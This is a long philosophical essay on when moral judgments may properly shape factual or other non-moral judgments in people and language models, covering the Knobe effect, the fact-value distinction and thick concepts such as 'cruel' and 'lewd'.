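# When Moral Judgment May Properly Shape Non-Moral Judgment, in People and in AI Systems

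## Five ways a moral judgment can affect a non-moral one

People's moral views affect their answers to questions that look purely factual, such as whether someone acted intentionally, what caused an accident, or whether a person was free to do otherwise. Psychologists and philosophers have studied this influence in people since at least the 1990s, and more recently researchers have looked for it in language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe describes an experiment about a company chairman who knew how a profitable program would affect the environment and did not care. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally when the program was harmful, but most denied that he helped it intentionally when the program was beneficial. In an experiment reported in *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya,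 2026), the language model Qwen2.5 7B gave a low mark for grammar to a grammatically correct sentence about a parent abandoning children at a rest stop.

Moral judgment may properly influence the answer in the chairman's case. The ordinary meaning of "intentionally" may include whether the act was wrong, or the harm may reveal something about the chairman, since most people would hesitate before doing such damage and the chairman did not. Researchers still disagree about both explanations, but either, if correct, would make the answer reasonable. There is no comparable justification for the influence on the grammar mark, because whether a sentence is well formed depends on the form and order of its words, not on the cruelty of the act it describes. The human raters whom Cho and colleagues recruited showed no tendency to let cruelty affect their grammar marks.

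Moral judgments affect more than judgments about intentional action. Knobe collects experiments in which they also alter what people say about what an agent decided or knew, whether a doctor ended a life or allowed it to end, and whether someone is happy. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, by Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, describes a study about a captain who can save a ship in a storm only by throwing something heavy overboard. People were more inclined to say that the storm forced him to do it when he threw his wife's cargo overboard than when he threw his wife overboard.

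### Judgments and norms

A descriptive judgment is about how things are, such as what happened, what caused it, or what someone intended. An evaluative judgment says that something is good or bad, right or wrong, and moral judgments are one kind. A sentence's topic does not determine which kind of judgment it expresses. "My grandmother thought it wrong to play cards on Sundays" is about morality, but it is descriptive, and someone who disagrees with her can assert it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* notes that one can describe the moralities of various groups without making any normative claim.

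Grammar is an awkward case because a grammar mark measures a sentence against a standard. Cho and colleagues therefore treat moral, grammatical and economic goodness as three kinds of value, and on that view the model's fault was to mix one kind with another. Whether or not that view is right, the mark is non-moral, so we can ask, as with the chairman, whether a moral reaction should influence it.

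Many of the experiments concern norms. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) distinguish statistical norms, which are about how often things happen, from prescriptive norms, which are about what ought to happen. A day can be colder than the norm for the season without anyone having done wrong. Danks, Rose and Machery give a social example in *Demoralizing causation*. More men than women are philosophers of science, but that is no reason to think it ought to be so.

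There are several kinds of prescriptive norm. Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish moral norms, whose violation is wrong in itself, from the rules of law and institutions, and from norms of proper functioning, which apply to machines and bodily organs. A conventional norm, such as a dress code, holds because a group has adopted it. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether children grasp the difference between moral and conventional norms. The experimenter describes a misdeed, then asks whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or time. By the age of four, most children answer differently about hitting another child than about breaking a convention, such as by wearing pajamas to school. They usually say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says.

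Researchers dispute how far this result extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that Turiel tied morality to harm, injustice and the violation of rights, and that Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt replied that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of transgressions as moral. An experimenter who means to vary only a convention may therefore be varying a moral norm for some participants. The difference affects how results should be interpreted, because if breaking a dress code shifts people's judgments about intention as much as hurting someone does, the shift is probably not caused by moral wrongness itself.

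### The five kinds of influence

In *constitutive influence*, moral considerations are part of the meaning of the concept a person applies. Suppose a dog in a yard has had no food for two days, and both its owner and the mail carrier have walked past it each morning. Only the owner has neglected it, because to neglect something is to withhold care one owes it. An observer who recorded the dog's weight and everyone's movements, but refused to consider who owed the dog care, could not tell whether anyone had neglected it.

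In *evidential influence*, the fact that someone broke a norm is evidence about something non-moral, often the person's state of mind, but the meaning of the concept doesn't change. *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* (Uttich and Lombrozo, 2010) illustrates this with academic dress. An observer learns nothing about a commencement speaker's tastes from their black gown, because the occasion calls for one. Someone who wears the same gown in a café may believe that it is commencement day, or may want to look scholarly. A norm gives people a reason to comply, so compliance needs no further explanation. When someone breaks the norm, an observer can infer that they had a reason that outweighed the reason to comply.

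The gown example involves a convention, but the inference works the same way for a moral norm. Someone who thinks academic dress is absurd can still draw the conclusion about the café if they know the custom and assume the wearer does too. Evidential influence can therefore depend on the descriptive judgment that a norm is in force, without the observer holding any moral conviction.

*Threshold influence* concerns how much evidence a person requires before accepting a claim and acting on it. A cook who is 95 percent sure that a sauce contains no peanuts may reasonably serve it to a guest who dislikes them, but should check the label before serving it to a guest with a severe allergy. The cook's credence, or degree of confidence in the claim from 0 to 1, is 0.95 in both cases. The allergy raises the credence the cook needs before serving the sauce. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua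 Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot escape this influence. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. The seriousness of a mistake does not justify changing the credence itself, so a cook who came to think the sauce more likely to contain peanuts because the guest was allergic would be reasoning badly.

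In *selective influence*, moral considerations affect which true facts, causes or alternatives a person treats as relevant. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a student who failed a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both statements may be true, but only the one about drinking deserves her attention, because it points to something she could sensibly change. Norms help to guide this selection. Phillips and colleagues give a moral example. When a man insults a homeless person, it seems relevant that he could have helped instead, but when he helps, nobody watching dwells on how he could have insulted them instead. Selection need not introduce any falsehood, but it can mislead a listener who takes the selected cause to be the only one.

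The last way is *distorting influence*, in which a moral reaction shifts a judgment without being part of its meaning, evidence for it, or a reason about thresholds or relevance. In Knobe's example, Bill's girlfriend has slept with John, and Bill concludes that John's poetry was never any good. Bill's standards for poetry don't include sexual conduct, but his anger has interfered with how he applies them. The model's grammar mark looks like the same kind of case.

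Real cases are harder to sort than invented ones because different kinds of influence can produce identical answers to a questionnaire. Researchers disagree widely about the chairman case, for example. Knobe holds that moral considerations are part of people's basic competence with the concept of intentional action. Uttich and Lombrozo hold that people treat the chairman's breach of a norm as evidence about his mind, and Phillips and colleagues trace the effect to the alternatives that people regard as relevant. The psychologist Mark Alicke has defended a less flattering account of such judgments, in which people blame first and then look for grounds. These accounts differ in what they predict beyond the single question. Danks and colleagues contrast two of the predictions for judgments about causes. If norms are part of causal thinking itself, their influence should appear wherever people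 think about causes, whereas on Alicke's account people first reach a neutral judgment and adjust it only where there is someone to blame or praise.

### What "legitimate" can mean

Calling such an influence legitimate can mean that the resulting judgment is correct, that the reasoning behind it is sound, or that the person who made the judgment would endorse the influence if they learned of it. Each of these can be true without the others.

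A homeowner hears that her builder has left his wife, and from then on she feels sure that her new roof will leak. It does leak, so her judgment was correct, but her reasoning was poor because the state of a man's marriage is no guide to the quality of his roofing. If she were told that gossip had influenced her, she might be embarrassed. She might instead defend the influence by insisting that a man who breaks one promise will also cut corners on a roof, but it would still be unsound. If the builder had instead lied to her about his previous jobs, that would be decent evidence about the quality of his work, yet she might disown her suspicion as uncharitable. She could also reason well and still be wrong, if she commissioned a thorough survey and reasonably trusted its favorable result, but the roof later leaked.

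Soundness is the most useful of the three for assessing a general pattern of influence. A lucky guess about one roof is a poor guide to the next, and people can endorse their prejudices on reflection. Correctness is useful over many cases, because an influence that makes predictions less accurate on average is hard to defend as evidence. Endorsement matters most when the dispute is about meaning, because the considered usage of competent speakers helps determine what a word like "neglect" means.

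The reasons that could justify a judgment can also differ from the reasons that produced it. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, gives the example of Peter, who becomes a vegetarian to fit in with his vegetarian friends. His choice also reduces his carbon footprint and prevents animal suffering, which help to justify it, but they are not why he made it. Similarly, a good argument that wrongness *could* bear on whether the chairman acted intentionally does not show that the people who judged that he did were responding to wrongness in the way the argument describes.

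Ward also points out that a value can shape a choice without being among the chooser's motives. Keira, who wants to save money, lists the ten cheapest dogs at the shelter, and her son Randall picks the cutest. Her frugality shaped his choice, though he never thought about price. Similarly, the values of the people who wrote a language model's training text or rated its answers can affect its output, even if the model has no motives of its own.

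### Language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. These probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers (about seven billion in Qwen2.5 7B), which training adjusts so that the predictions fit a vast body of existing text.

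A base model has had only this training in prediction. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with five more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

Fine-tuning is further training on more specific material. Developers typically turn a base model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on examples of instructions being followed well and on people's preferences between rival answers. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version helps researchers find out which stage of training introduced a moral influence.

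Internal activations are the numbers a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record these numbers, or change them and observe how the output changes. Cho and colleagues, for instance, subtracted the average activations for sentences about bad deeds from the average for sentences about good ones. The result is a direction in the model's activations that tracks moral value.

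Millions of people now ask AI systems factual questions: whether a politician misled the public on purpose, what caused a flood, how risky a medicine is. A friend with strong opinions sways a few people, who know the friend and can make allowances. A widely used model can repeat the same slant to everyone in a neutral tone, and users are unlikely to notice that the moral content of a question has changed the answer. Removing all moral influence would cause other errors. A model that ignored who owed care to whom would misuse the word "neglect", and one that treated a peanut allergy like a dislike of peanuts could give dangerous cooking advice. But if a teacher graded essays using a model with Qwen2.5 7B's fault, a well-written account of a massacre might lose marks for grammar, and the score wouldn't show why.

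## The fact-value distinction and what it rules out

The objection to a model that gives a low grammar score to a well-written account of a massacre rests on the idea that how bad something is has no bearing on the other facts about it. Philosophers call this idea the fact-value distinction, but they use that name for at least three claims. The *logical* claim is that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. The *semantic* claim is that evaluative words such as "good" and "wrong" have a different kind of meaning from descriptive words. The *epistemic* claim is that how good or bad something would be if it were true is no evidence that it is true.

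Suppose Anna says of a government policy, "It killed 400 people, so it was wrong." Ben, who has seen no figures, says, "It was wrong, so it must have killed many people." Anna argues from fact to value, and Ben from value to fact. Most people would be more suspicious of Ben's argument, but according to the logical claim, both arguments lack a premise connecting the fact to the value.

### No "ought" from "is"

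The logical claim goes back to a paragraph by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in the section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* called *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Hume complains that writers on morality begin by arguing about God or human affairs in sentences built on "is", then switch without saying so to sentences built on "ought". Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he thinks they should explain how they can deduce "ought" sentences from "is" sentences, which are entirely different in kind.

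Hume's argument depends on an unstated premise about logic. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, identifies it as the principle, widely believed at the time, that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was missing from the premises. Since sentences about what is the case do not contain "ought", no valid argument leads from them alone to a conclusion that does. Pigden thinks Hume wanted this result in order to rule out proving moral principles like theorems, by deducing them from self-evident non-moral truths.

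Anna's argument therefore needs another premise, perhaps that a policy that kills people is wrong unless it saves many more. She and most of her listeners probably believe this, so she doesn't bother to say it. But stating it lets a defender of the policy dispute it or ask how many lives the policy saved.

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, who had earlier defended the logical claim, found a problem with it. *Minding the Is-Ought Gap* discusses his example, which starts from the fact that the English commonly drink tea. It follows that either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, since an "either-or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. If this either-or sentence is moral, Prior has derived a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it is non-moral, he can combine it with another non-moral premise, that the English do *not* commonly drink tea,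 and validly conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The added premise is false, but an argument with a false premise can still be valid. Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that the dilemma assumes every sentence is either moral or non-moral.

Pigden replies that the moral content of the first conclusion makes no difference to the argument's validity. The argument is just as valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "are hedgehogs". He proves a repaired principle, on which any non-logical term that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises can be replaced in this way. The principle applies to hedgehogs as much as to morality, because nobody can deduce a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them. Pigden concludes that the logical claim is true but does not support the idea of a special gulf between fact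 and value.

Gillian Russell gives a different proof in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. She considers all possible worlds and marks some as ideal, so that "people ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. She calls a sentence normative if changing only the marks could turn it from true to false. Changing the marks never makes a true descriptive premise false, so if some change makes the conclusion false, the argument is invalid. An argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion can therefore be valid only if the premises guarantee the conclusion whichever worlds are marked. Prior's first argument meets this condition, since the fact about tea makes the either-or sentence true whichever worlds are ideal. His second argument uses the either-or sentence as a premise, and Russell counts that sentence as normative, so he has not derived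 an "ought" from descriptive premises alone.

Russell's exception also covers a more serious counterexample. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so if nobody can reach a drowning sailor, nobody is obliged to. This inference validly derives a normative conclusion from a descriptive premise, but it is harmless because no choice of ideals could require the impossible.

Ben argues in the opposite direction, from "wrong" to "killed many", but the logical claim applies to his argument too. If the policy's wrongness entailed many deaths, then the absence of many deaths would entail that the policy was not wrong, and the logical claim rules out deriving a moral conclusion from a descriptive premise. Ben's argument is therefore not a valid deduction, but this is a very weak criticism. "The grass is wet, so it rained" is not a valid deduction either, and it may still be a sensible inference.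 People who estimate a death toll or judge what a chairman intended are weighing evidence and seldom deduce anything, so the logical claim alone does not show that they have made a mistake.

### Descriptive and evaluative meaning

In some arguments, the conclusion follows from the premise because of what the words mean, not because of the argument's form. Pigden's example is "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife." The argument "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form, but its premise is true and its conclusion is false. The conclusion about Fritz follows because of the meaning of "bachelor". Someone can therefore accept the logical claim and still ask whether the meaning of "wrong" might link it to descriptions in the same way. Defenders of the semantic claim deny that it does.

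G. E. Moore argued for this in *Principia Ethica* (1903) with what philosophers now call the open question argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. But people can sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good, and they disagree about the answer. So "good" does not mean "pleasant", and Moore thought every other definition would fail the same test. Shackel (2021) describes the whole argument as a process of elimination in which good must be complex, meaningless or simple, and Moore rules out the first two.

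One standard objection is that a question can be open even when two terms pick out the same thing. Someone who knows what "water" means can sensibly ask whether water is H2O. This objection weakens Moore's view of what goodness is more than it weakens a claim about what "good" means. Pigden's *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989) distinguishes the thesis that there are special moral properties from the thesis that moral words have no natural synonyms. The second thesis looks plausible for "wrong". A minister who admits the 400 deaths but denies that the policy was wrong is clearly not contradicting himself, as he would be if "wrong" just meant "killed many people".

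Moore didn't explain why every definition should fail. Philippa Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, describes how later philosophers explained it by giving evaluative words a special function that descriptions lack. A. J. Ayer thought this function was to express feeling. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he held that telling someone he acted wrongly in stealing money states only that he stole it, and adds disapproval, as a tone of horror might. He relied on a test of meaning favored by the logical positivists, philosophers who took science as their model of knowledge. Under this test, a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. Ayer argued that "Stealing is wrong" meets neither condition, so it states nothing and its function must be to express or arouse feeling.

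R. M. Hare thought that evaluative words commend and prescribe. On his view, anyone who sincerely calls an act wrong is motivated against it. No description involves such a commitment, so no description can mean the same as a moral judgment. An argument for a moral conclusion must therefore combine a description, such as "this is stealing", with a general principle, such as "stealing is wrong". Foot objects that anyone could then escape any moral argument by rejecting the principle.

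Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002) attacks the positivist test that Ayer relied on. Physicists talk about electrons, which nobody can observe directly. By 1938 the leading positivist Rudolf Carnap had accepted such terms as meaningful, so long as the theory as a whole helped predict experience. The positivists then had no simple way to say which individual sentences state facts, and so no clear class of facts to contrast with values. Putnam adds that the test fails by its own standard, since "cognitively meaningful" is not a term of logic, observation or physics.

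### Promises and rudeness

John Searle tried to refute the doctrine with a single case. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, sets out five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith.
3. Jones has undertaken an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under that obligation.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle gets from the words to the promise by adding facts about English and about the circumstances, such as that Jones is speaking seriously and isn't acting in a play. The next step holds because promising is, by definition, undertaking an obligation. The last two steps hold provided other things are equal. Searle maintains that none of these additions is a moral premise.

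Sikora (1975), in *Facts, Promising and Obligation*, accepts that a promise creates an obligation but denies that facts alone can settle whether somebody has promised. Judith and James Thomson found the moral premise of Searle's argument in the phrase "other things being equal". Jones might need the money to save a relative's life, and deciding whether that outweighs the promise looks like a moral judgment. Searle answers that often nobody has a reason to offer against paying, and then there is nothing to evaluate. He could also move the phrase into the conclusion, which would become "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden agrees that this would still be a moral conclusion, so he doesn't think the Thomsons' objection is enough to defeat the argument.

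Hare raises a deeper objection, that a person can understand promising perfectly well and still reject the whole practice. William Godwin, a radical writer of the 1790s, understood the word "promise" but held that whether you should do something depends on whether it is right, not on whether you promised to do it. Pigden makes the same point with a duel. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting against the nation's liberties, and Wellington challenged him. Under the rules of dueling, Winchelsea ought to have apologized or fought, but it doesn't follow that he had any moral duty to take part in what Godwin called "a scene of deliberate murder".

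Searle replied to parallels of this kind that obligations depend on consent, and Winchelsea never consented to be challenged. Pigden thinks this misdescribes the concept of obligation, since people throughout history have believed they had duties to parents and kings that they never agreed to. If Pigden is right, Searle has derived only that Jones ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*, which is a descriptive fact that even an anthropologist who thought promising absurd could report.

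Foot's own counterexample is the word "rude". Calling behavior rude expresses disapproval, so by the usual tests the word is evaluative. But it also has fixed conditions of use. Roughly, behavior is rude if it causes offense by showing a lack of respect. Foot argues that someone who admits that a remark caused this kind of offense cannot deny that it was rude. Nor can he decide for himself that walking slowly up to a front door is rude. If he says it is, he has stopped using the concept. In this case, then, a descriptive premise settles an evaluative question.

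Hare replied with a classroom incident. One boy spat in another's face, and the victim quietly hit him. When the teacher called this rude, the victim grinned at his opponent and agreed. Hare thought he had accepted the description without condemning the act. Putnam answered that the boy may have meant that rudeness is bad but that his opponent deserved it. "It is sometimes right to be rude" is worth saying because rudeness counts against an act, whereas nobody needs to be told that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

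Putnam has the stronger argument in this exchange, but Foot's example proves less than it might seem to. She concedes that a man may refuse to talk of politeness and rudeness at all, as Godwin refused to treat promises as binding. Her argument shows that anyone who uses the word "rude" must accept the evidence for applying it. It leaves open whether he has to use the word, and whether "wrong" is tied to descriptions as tightly as "rude" is. Foot believed that "wrong" is tied to them at least loosely. She could not see what it would mean to call something a duty without some account of why it mattered, such as the harm that neglecting it would do.

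Putnam accepts a distinction between facts and values but rejects a *dichotomy*, the assumption that every judgment must fall on one side or the other and that everything on the value side is beyond rational argument. He compares the distinction to the one between chemical judgments and all others, which is useful and has no grand consequences. Ordinary distinctions have a limited range, he says, and nobody is surprised when they fail to apply. His main evidence that the fact-value distinction is limited in this way is words such as "cruel", which seem to describe and evaluate at once.

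### Badness as evidence

The epistemic claim has no source as famous as Hume's paragraph or Moore's question. Hume comes close when he says that people find it hard to admit an enemy's voice is musical, though someone with a fine ear and enough self-command can separate the pleasure of the voice from hostility toward the enemy. Hume thought musicality was a matter of pleasure, so his listener is keeping two kinds of value apart, as the raters in Cho and colleagues' experiment did with morality and grammar. Judging factual questions about an enemy, such as how many people he has killed, takes the same self-command.

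Evidence for a claim is something we would be more likely to find if the claim were true than if it were false. Whether or not four hundred people died, we would know equally well that their deaths would be terrible, so knowing this gives us no reason to think that they did die.

The epistemic claim should be that the goodness or badness of an outcome is not *by itself* evidence about whether it will happen. Some process must connect the two. For example, it would be terrible for a busy bridge to collapse, and that is some reason to expect it to stand, because engineers know how terrible a collapse would be and build accordingly. The evidence here is a fact about engineers, and someone indifferent to the deaths could use it too. Similarly, someone who believed that a benevolent god arranges events could treat the goodness of an outcome as evidence that it will happen, but would need reasons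 to believe in the god.

Putnam raises a more general challenge, arguing that scientists' preferences for simple and coherent theories are also value judgments. If so, values already help determine what we should believe. But he also says that these values are tied to the concern to describe the world correctly, which differs from the concern behind ethical values. If a theory of how a plague spreads is simple, that is a virtue of the theory rather than of the plague. The epistemic claim is therefore compatible with preferring simple theories, as long as the claim is about the moral value of the events described. It is also compatible with threshold influence, which does not change anyone's credence.

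Ben's argument is slightly different, because he starts from the claim that the policy *was* wrong, and a policy's wrongness may well depend on how many people it killed. If he could learn that it was wrong without first learning the death toll, he might have real evidence about how many people died.

He might know the policy is wrong because a careful friend, who judges policies mainly by how many people they kill, has studied it and condemned it. Her verdict is then evidence of many deaths, much as a doctor's grave expression is evidence of a bad test result. Or he might think the policy wrong because the ministry skipped the safety trials that the law required. If untested products tend to kill more people, the skipped trials themselves support his estimate. The ministry's breach of the rule is the same kind of fact as Jones's obligation under the rules of promising, so this is evidential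 influence, which the epistemic claim permits.

If Ben condemns the policy because the minister insulted a minority while announcing it, he has no reason to raise his estimate of the deaths, even if his anger is justified. He would need something that connects the insult to the deaths, such as evidence that the ministry was careless with that minority's lives.

### Which claim a charge of error needs

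Anyone who argues from the separation of facts and values that people are wrong to call the chairman's harm intentional has to say which separation they mean. The logical claim does not support this argument, because the people in the experiment were not offering a deduction. The semantic claim would support it only if "intentionally" were a purely descriptive word, which researchers dispute. Even if Moore, Ayer and Hare were right about "good" and "wrong", it would not follow that "intentionally" contains no evaluation, and Putnam's point about limited distinctions is a reason not to assume it. Whether a word contains an evaluation has to be settled separately for each word.

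The epistemic claim explains most of what is wrong in clear cases of error. Neither Bill's anger at John nor the affair that caused it is evidence about John's poems. Calling the influence an error also requires a small semantic premise, that sexual conduct is not part of what "good poetry" means. If it were, the influence would be constitutive. Few people would dispute that premise about poetry, or the corresponding one about grammar, but whether moral considerations are part of what "intentionally" means is the main point in dispute. And if Uttich and Lombrozo are right that the influence in the chairman's case is evidential, people's answers are also compatible with the epistemic claim.

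The epistemic claim also rules out an error that is easy to make without noticing. Suppose Ben heard a rumor that the policy had killed many people, and condemned it for that reason. Later he has forgotten the rumor but still remembers that the policy was wicked. If that memory makes him more confident that the policy killed many people, he has counted the rumor twice.

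## Thick concepts: words that describe and evaluate at once

Someone who hears only that a neighbor did something wrong can't tell whether he lied, stole or hit someone. If they hear that he did something cruel, they can infer that somebody suffered and that he either wanted this or did not care. Bernard Williams gave this difference its current name in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Words such as "wrong", "good" and "ought" express *thin* concepts, which evaluate with little description, while "cruel", "generous" and "tactful" express *thick* concepts, which seem to describe and evaluate at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams held that thick concepts are world-guided, because the facts determine whether they apply, and action-guiding, because their applying often gives someone a reason to act.

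Philosophers disagree about whether condemnation is part of what "cruel" means. If it is, moral views may properly affect which acts a person calls cruel, and the influence is constitutive. If people merely tend to condemn the acts they call cruel, a change in their moral views should not change which acts they call cruel.

### Where the line falls

"Cruel" is the standard example of a thick concept. "Brave" is nearly as clear, since it is usually praise and always implies some risk, but people disagree about whether it applies to a burglar who climbs ten floors in the dark, because some reserve the word for those who take risks for something worthwhile. "Chaste" describes sexual restraint, and it is praise only within a sexual morality that many people reject.

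"Healthy" is harder to classify. A pest controller can call a rat healthy and still want to kill it, so the word need not express approval. It does imply that the rat's organs work as they should, but that is a norm of proper functioning, not a moral one. Yet *They Had It Coming!* reports a finding by Varga, Latham and Machery that a person's moral character can influence whether others judge them to be healthy. If health is only proper functioning, this influence seems to distort their judgment, except when bad behavior is a symptom of illness, as a sudden change of temperament can be.

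The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* counts murder as a thick concept, but the word has two uses. A lawyer who thinks a homicide statute is absurd can still correctly report that a killing was murder under it. The report is a descriptive judgment about a rule, like the judgment that Winchelsea ought to have fought according to the rules of dueling. A protester who calls an execution murder knows it was lawful and means that nothing justified it.

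Samuel Scheffler argued that thickness may be a matter of degree, since words such as "fair" and "consent" have more descriptive content than "good" and less than "cruel". Hare compared words by asking which part of their meaning, the descriptive or the evaluative, speakers could change and still be understood. If admirers of ruthless business began to use "selfish" as praise, other people would understand them. If they used it to describe people who give their money away, everyone would think they had misunderstood the word. The result is reversed for "good", because we can understand a person who calls torture good, however appalling we find him, but not one who uses "good" to condemn.

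### Separating the description from the verdict

The simplest account of a thick concept is that it combines a description with a verdict. An ethnic slur for Germans works roughly like this, because it applies to all Germans and adds contempt. Anyone who knows who is German knows who the slur applies to, even if they don't share the contempt.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that the concepts of virtue and vice can't work this way. Applied to cruelty, his argument runs as follows:

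1. If a description alone settled which acts are cruel, an outsider could learn it and predict which new acts a community would call cruel, without trying to understand why its members condemn them.
2. No outsider could do this.
3. So no description alone settles which acts are cruel.

The second step seems plausible given the variety of cruel acts. A boy pulls the wings off a fly, a clerk holds back a prisoner's letters, and a mother praises one daughter in order to wound the other. It is hard to say what these acts share without relying on an understanding of cruelty. Many philosophers explain this difficulty by *shapelessness*, the thesis that the things an evaluative word applies to have no real similarity that anyone could identify in non-evaluative terms. This thesis is stronger than the claim that "cruel" has no descriptive synonym. Before hydrogen was known, "water" had no synonym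 in chemistry, but samples of water still shared a chemical structure that chemists could discover. If shapelessness is true, cruel acts have no comparable shared feature to discover.

Williams and Putnam used McDowell's argument to support the view that thick concepts are inseparable, meaning that no analysis can divide them into description and evaluation. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that nobody can tell which acts are cruel without making evaluations, but argue that this refutes only the simplest account, on which the description alone determines which acts the concept applies to. They propose two other ways to build a thick concept from descriptions and thin evaluations.

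The descriptive part of a thick concept can limit which features are relevant and leave the rest to evaluation. For example, someone who calls a distribution "just" is saying that it is good because of some feature of how it shares things out, without saying which feature. An egalitarian thinks the feature is equality, and someone else may think it is reward in proportion to merit. They can disagree about whether a distribution is just while using the same concept. But either would be misusing the word if they called a gift to a stranger distributively just merely because it was generous.

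The other way is to embed one evaluation inside the description. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because they died to preserve Greek civilization, whereas a man who dies refusing to hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. To call an act courageous, an observer has to judge how valuable its goal was. That is a different question from whether the act was good, because Greek civilization would have been worth preserving even if no one had needed courage to defend it.

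Cruelty can have the same structure. Putnam objected that "causes deep suffering" cannot be the descriptive part of "cruel". Surgeons before anesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel. Someone who debauches a talented young person to keep them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel without causing obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty involves causing some *evil*, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, and the waste of a great talent is an evil, or at least the loss of a great good.

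Jonathan Dancy objected to an earlier proposal of this kind by Allan Gibbard. He argued that any descriptive meaning can stand alone as a complete concept, so it makes no sense to say that a word has too little of it. Elstein and Hurka agree that the descriptive part of "distributively just" picks out a class, but that class is all distributions, including unjust ones. A more serious defense of inseparability is that an observer may be unable to tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters to courage without already having views about courage. The embedded evaluation would then depend on the thick concept it was supposed to explain. But in that case, a person could know that a cause was worth dying for and still have to find out separately whether it was worth sticking to under temptation. Elstein and Hurka find this very implausible, and they seem to be right. They have shown that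 McDowell's argument does not rule out separable parts, though they don't claim to have shown that every thick concept has them.

Defenders of inseparability also have to explain what "cruel" and "wrong" have in common if "cruel" does not contain a thinner evaluation such as "bad". Dancy suggests that cruelty and wrongness both matter to what we should do without needing further explanation, whereas water matters only to someone who has a use for it. That seems true of cruelty but is much less clear for lewdness. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" do not think an act's lewdness matters at all.

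### Rejecting the evaluation

Foot's critics answer her argument about rudeness with a parallel one about lewdness, which infers that a dance is lewd because it is an overt sexual display, and that it is bad in some way because it is lewd. A person can accept that the dance is an overt sexual display and deny that it is bad in any way without contradiction, so at least one of the two steps fails. It is then hard to see why the argument about rudeness should succeed.

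Foot had an answer to people who refuse to use a word like "lewd". Someone who agrees that a fruit is a dried plum may decline to call it a prune, but it is still a prune. Similarly, a person who dislikes the word "lewd" may be declining to say something true. This answer defends the step from "sexual display" to "lewd", so the argument then depends on the step from "lewd" to "bad".

People who object to such a word are often unwilling even to deny that it applies. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint will not want to say that Isolde is chaste. She will also avoid saying that Isolde isn't chaste, asking whether she is, or remarking that if Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan. If "chaste" meant something like "restrained, and good for being so", she should be happy to say that Isolde isn't chaste, because on her view nobody is. Her reluctance suggests that the word conveys praise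 whether she asserts or denies that Isolde is chaste. Similarly, a man who never joined the Communist Party will not want to answer yes or no when asked whether he regrets having been a member.

Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, takes this as evidence for a pragmatic account, on which the evaluation comes from how people use the word, not from its meaning. Everyone knows that people who say "lewd" mostly disapprove of what they describe, so listeners assume disapproval unless they have reason not to. The speaker is mainly saying what kind of display the dance was, and the disapproval stays in the background. This would explain why speakers can sometimes set the disapproval aside, as when a visitor complains that this year's carnival was fun but not lewd and hopes next year's will be lewd.

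Brent Kyle defends the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. "Isolde isn't chaste" normally suggests that she is *un*chaste, just as "he isn't happy" suggests that he is unhappy, and asking whether Isolde is chaste suggests that she might be. An objector rejects both suggestions, and so has reason to avoid these sentences even if the denial is strictly true. Kyle's explanation works for these sentences, though he needs two mechanisms where Väyrynen needs one. It does not account for the visitor to the carnival. Anyone who thinks the evaluation is part of what "lewd" means has to say either that the visitor was not using the word literally or that the complaint sounds odd, and many speakers don't find it odd.

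If "lewd" and "cruel" have purely descriptive meanings, as pragmatic accounts hold, one would expect to be able to state those meanings in other words, but philosophers have had little success. Väyrynen suggests that the meanings may vary with context, as what counts as generous differs between money and time. A second difficulty is that his strongest evidence comes from words whose evaluation many people reject, such as "lewd". Hardly anyone rejects the evaluation in "cruel", so there are few objectors whose reluctance to use the word could be observed, and "cruel" may not work the way "lewd" does.

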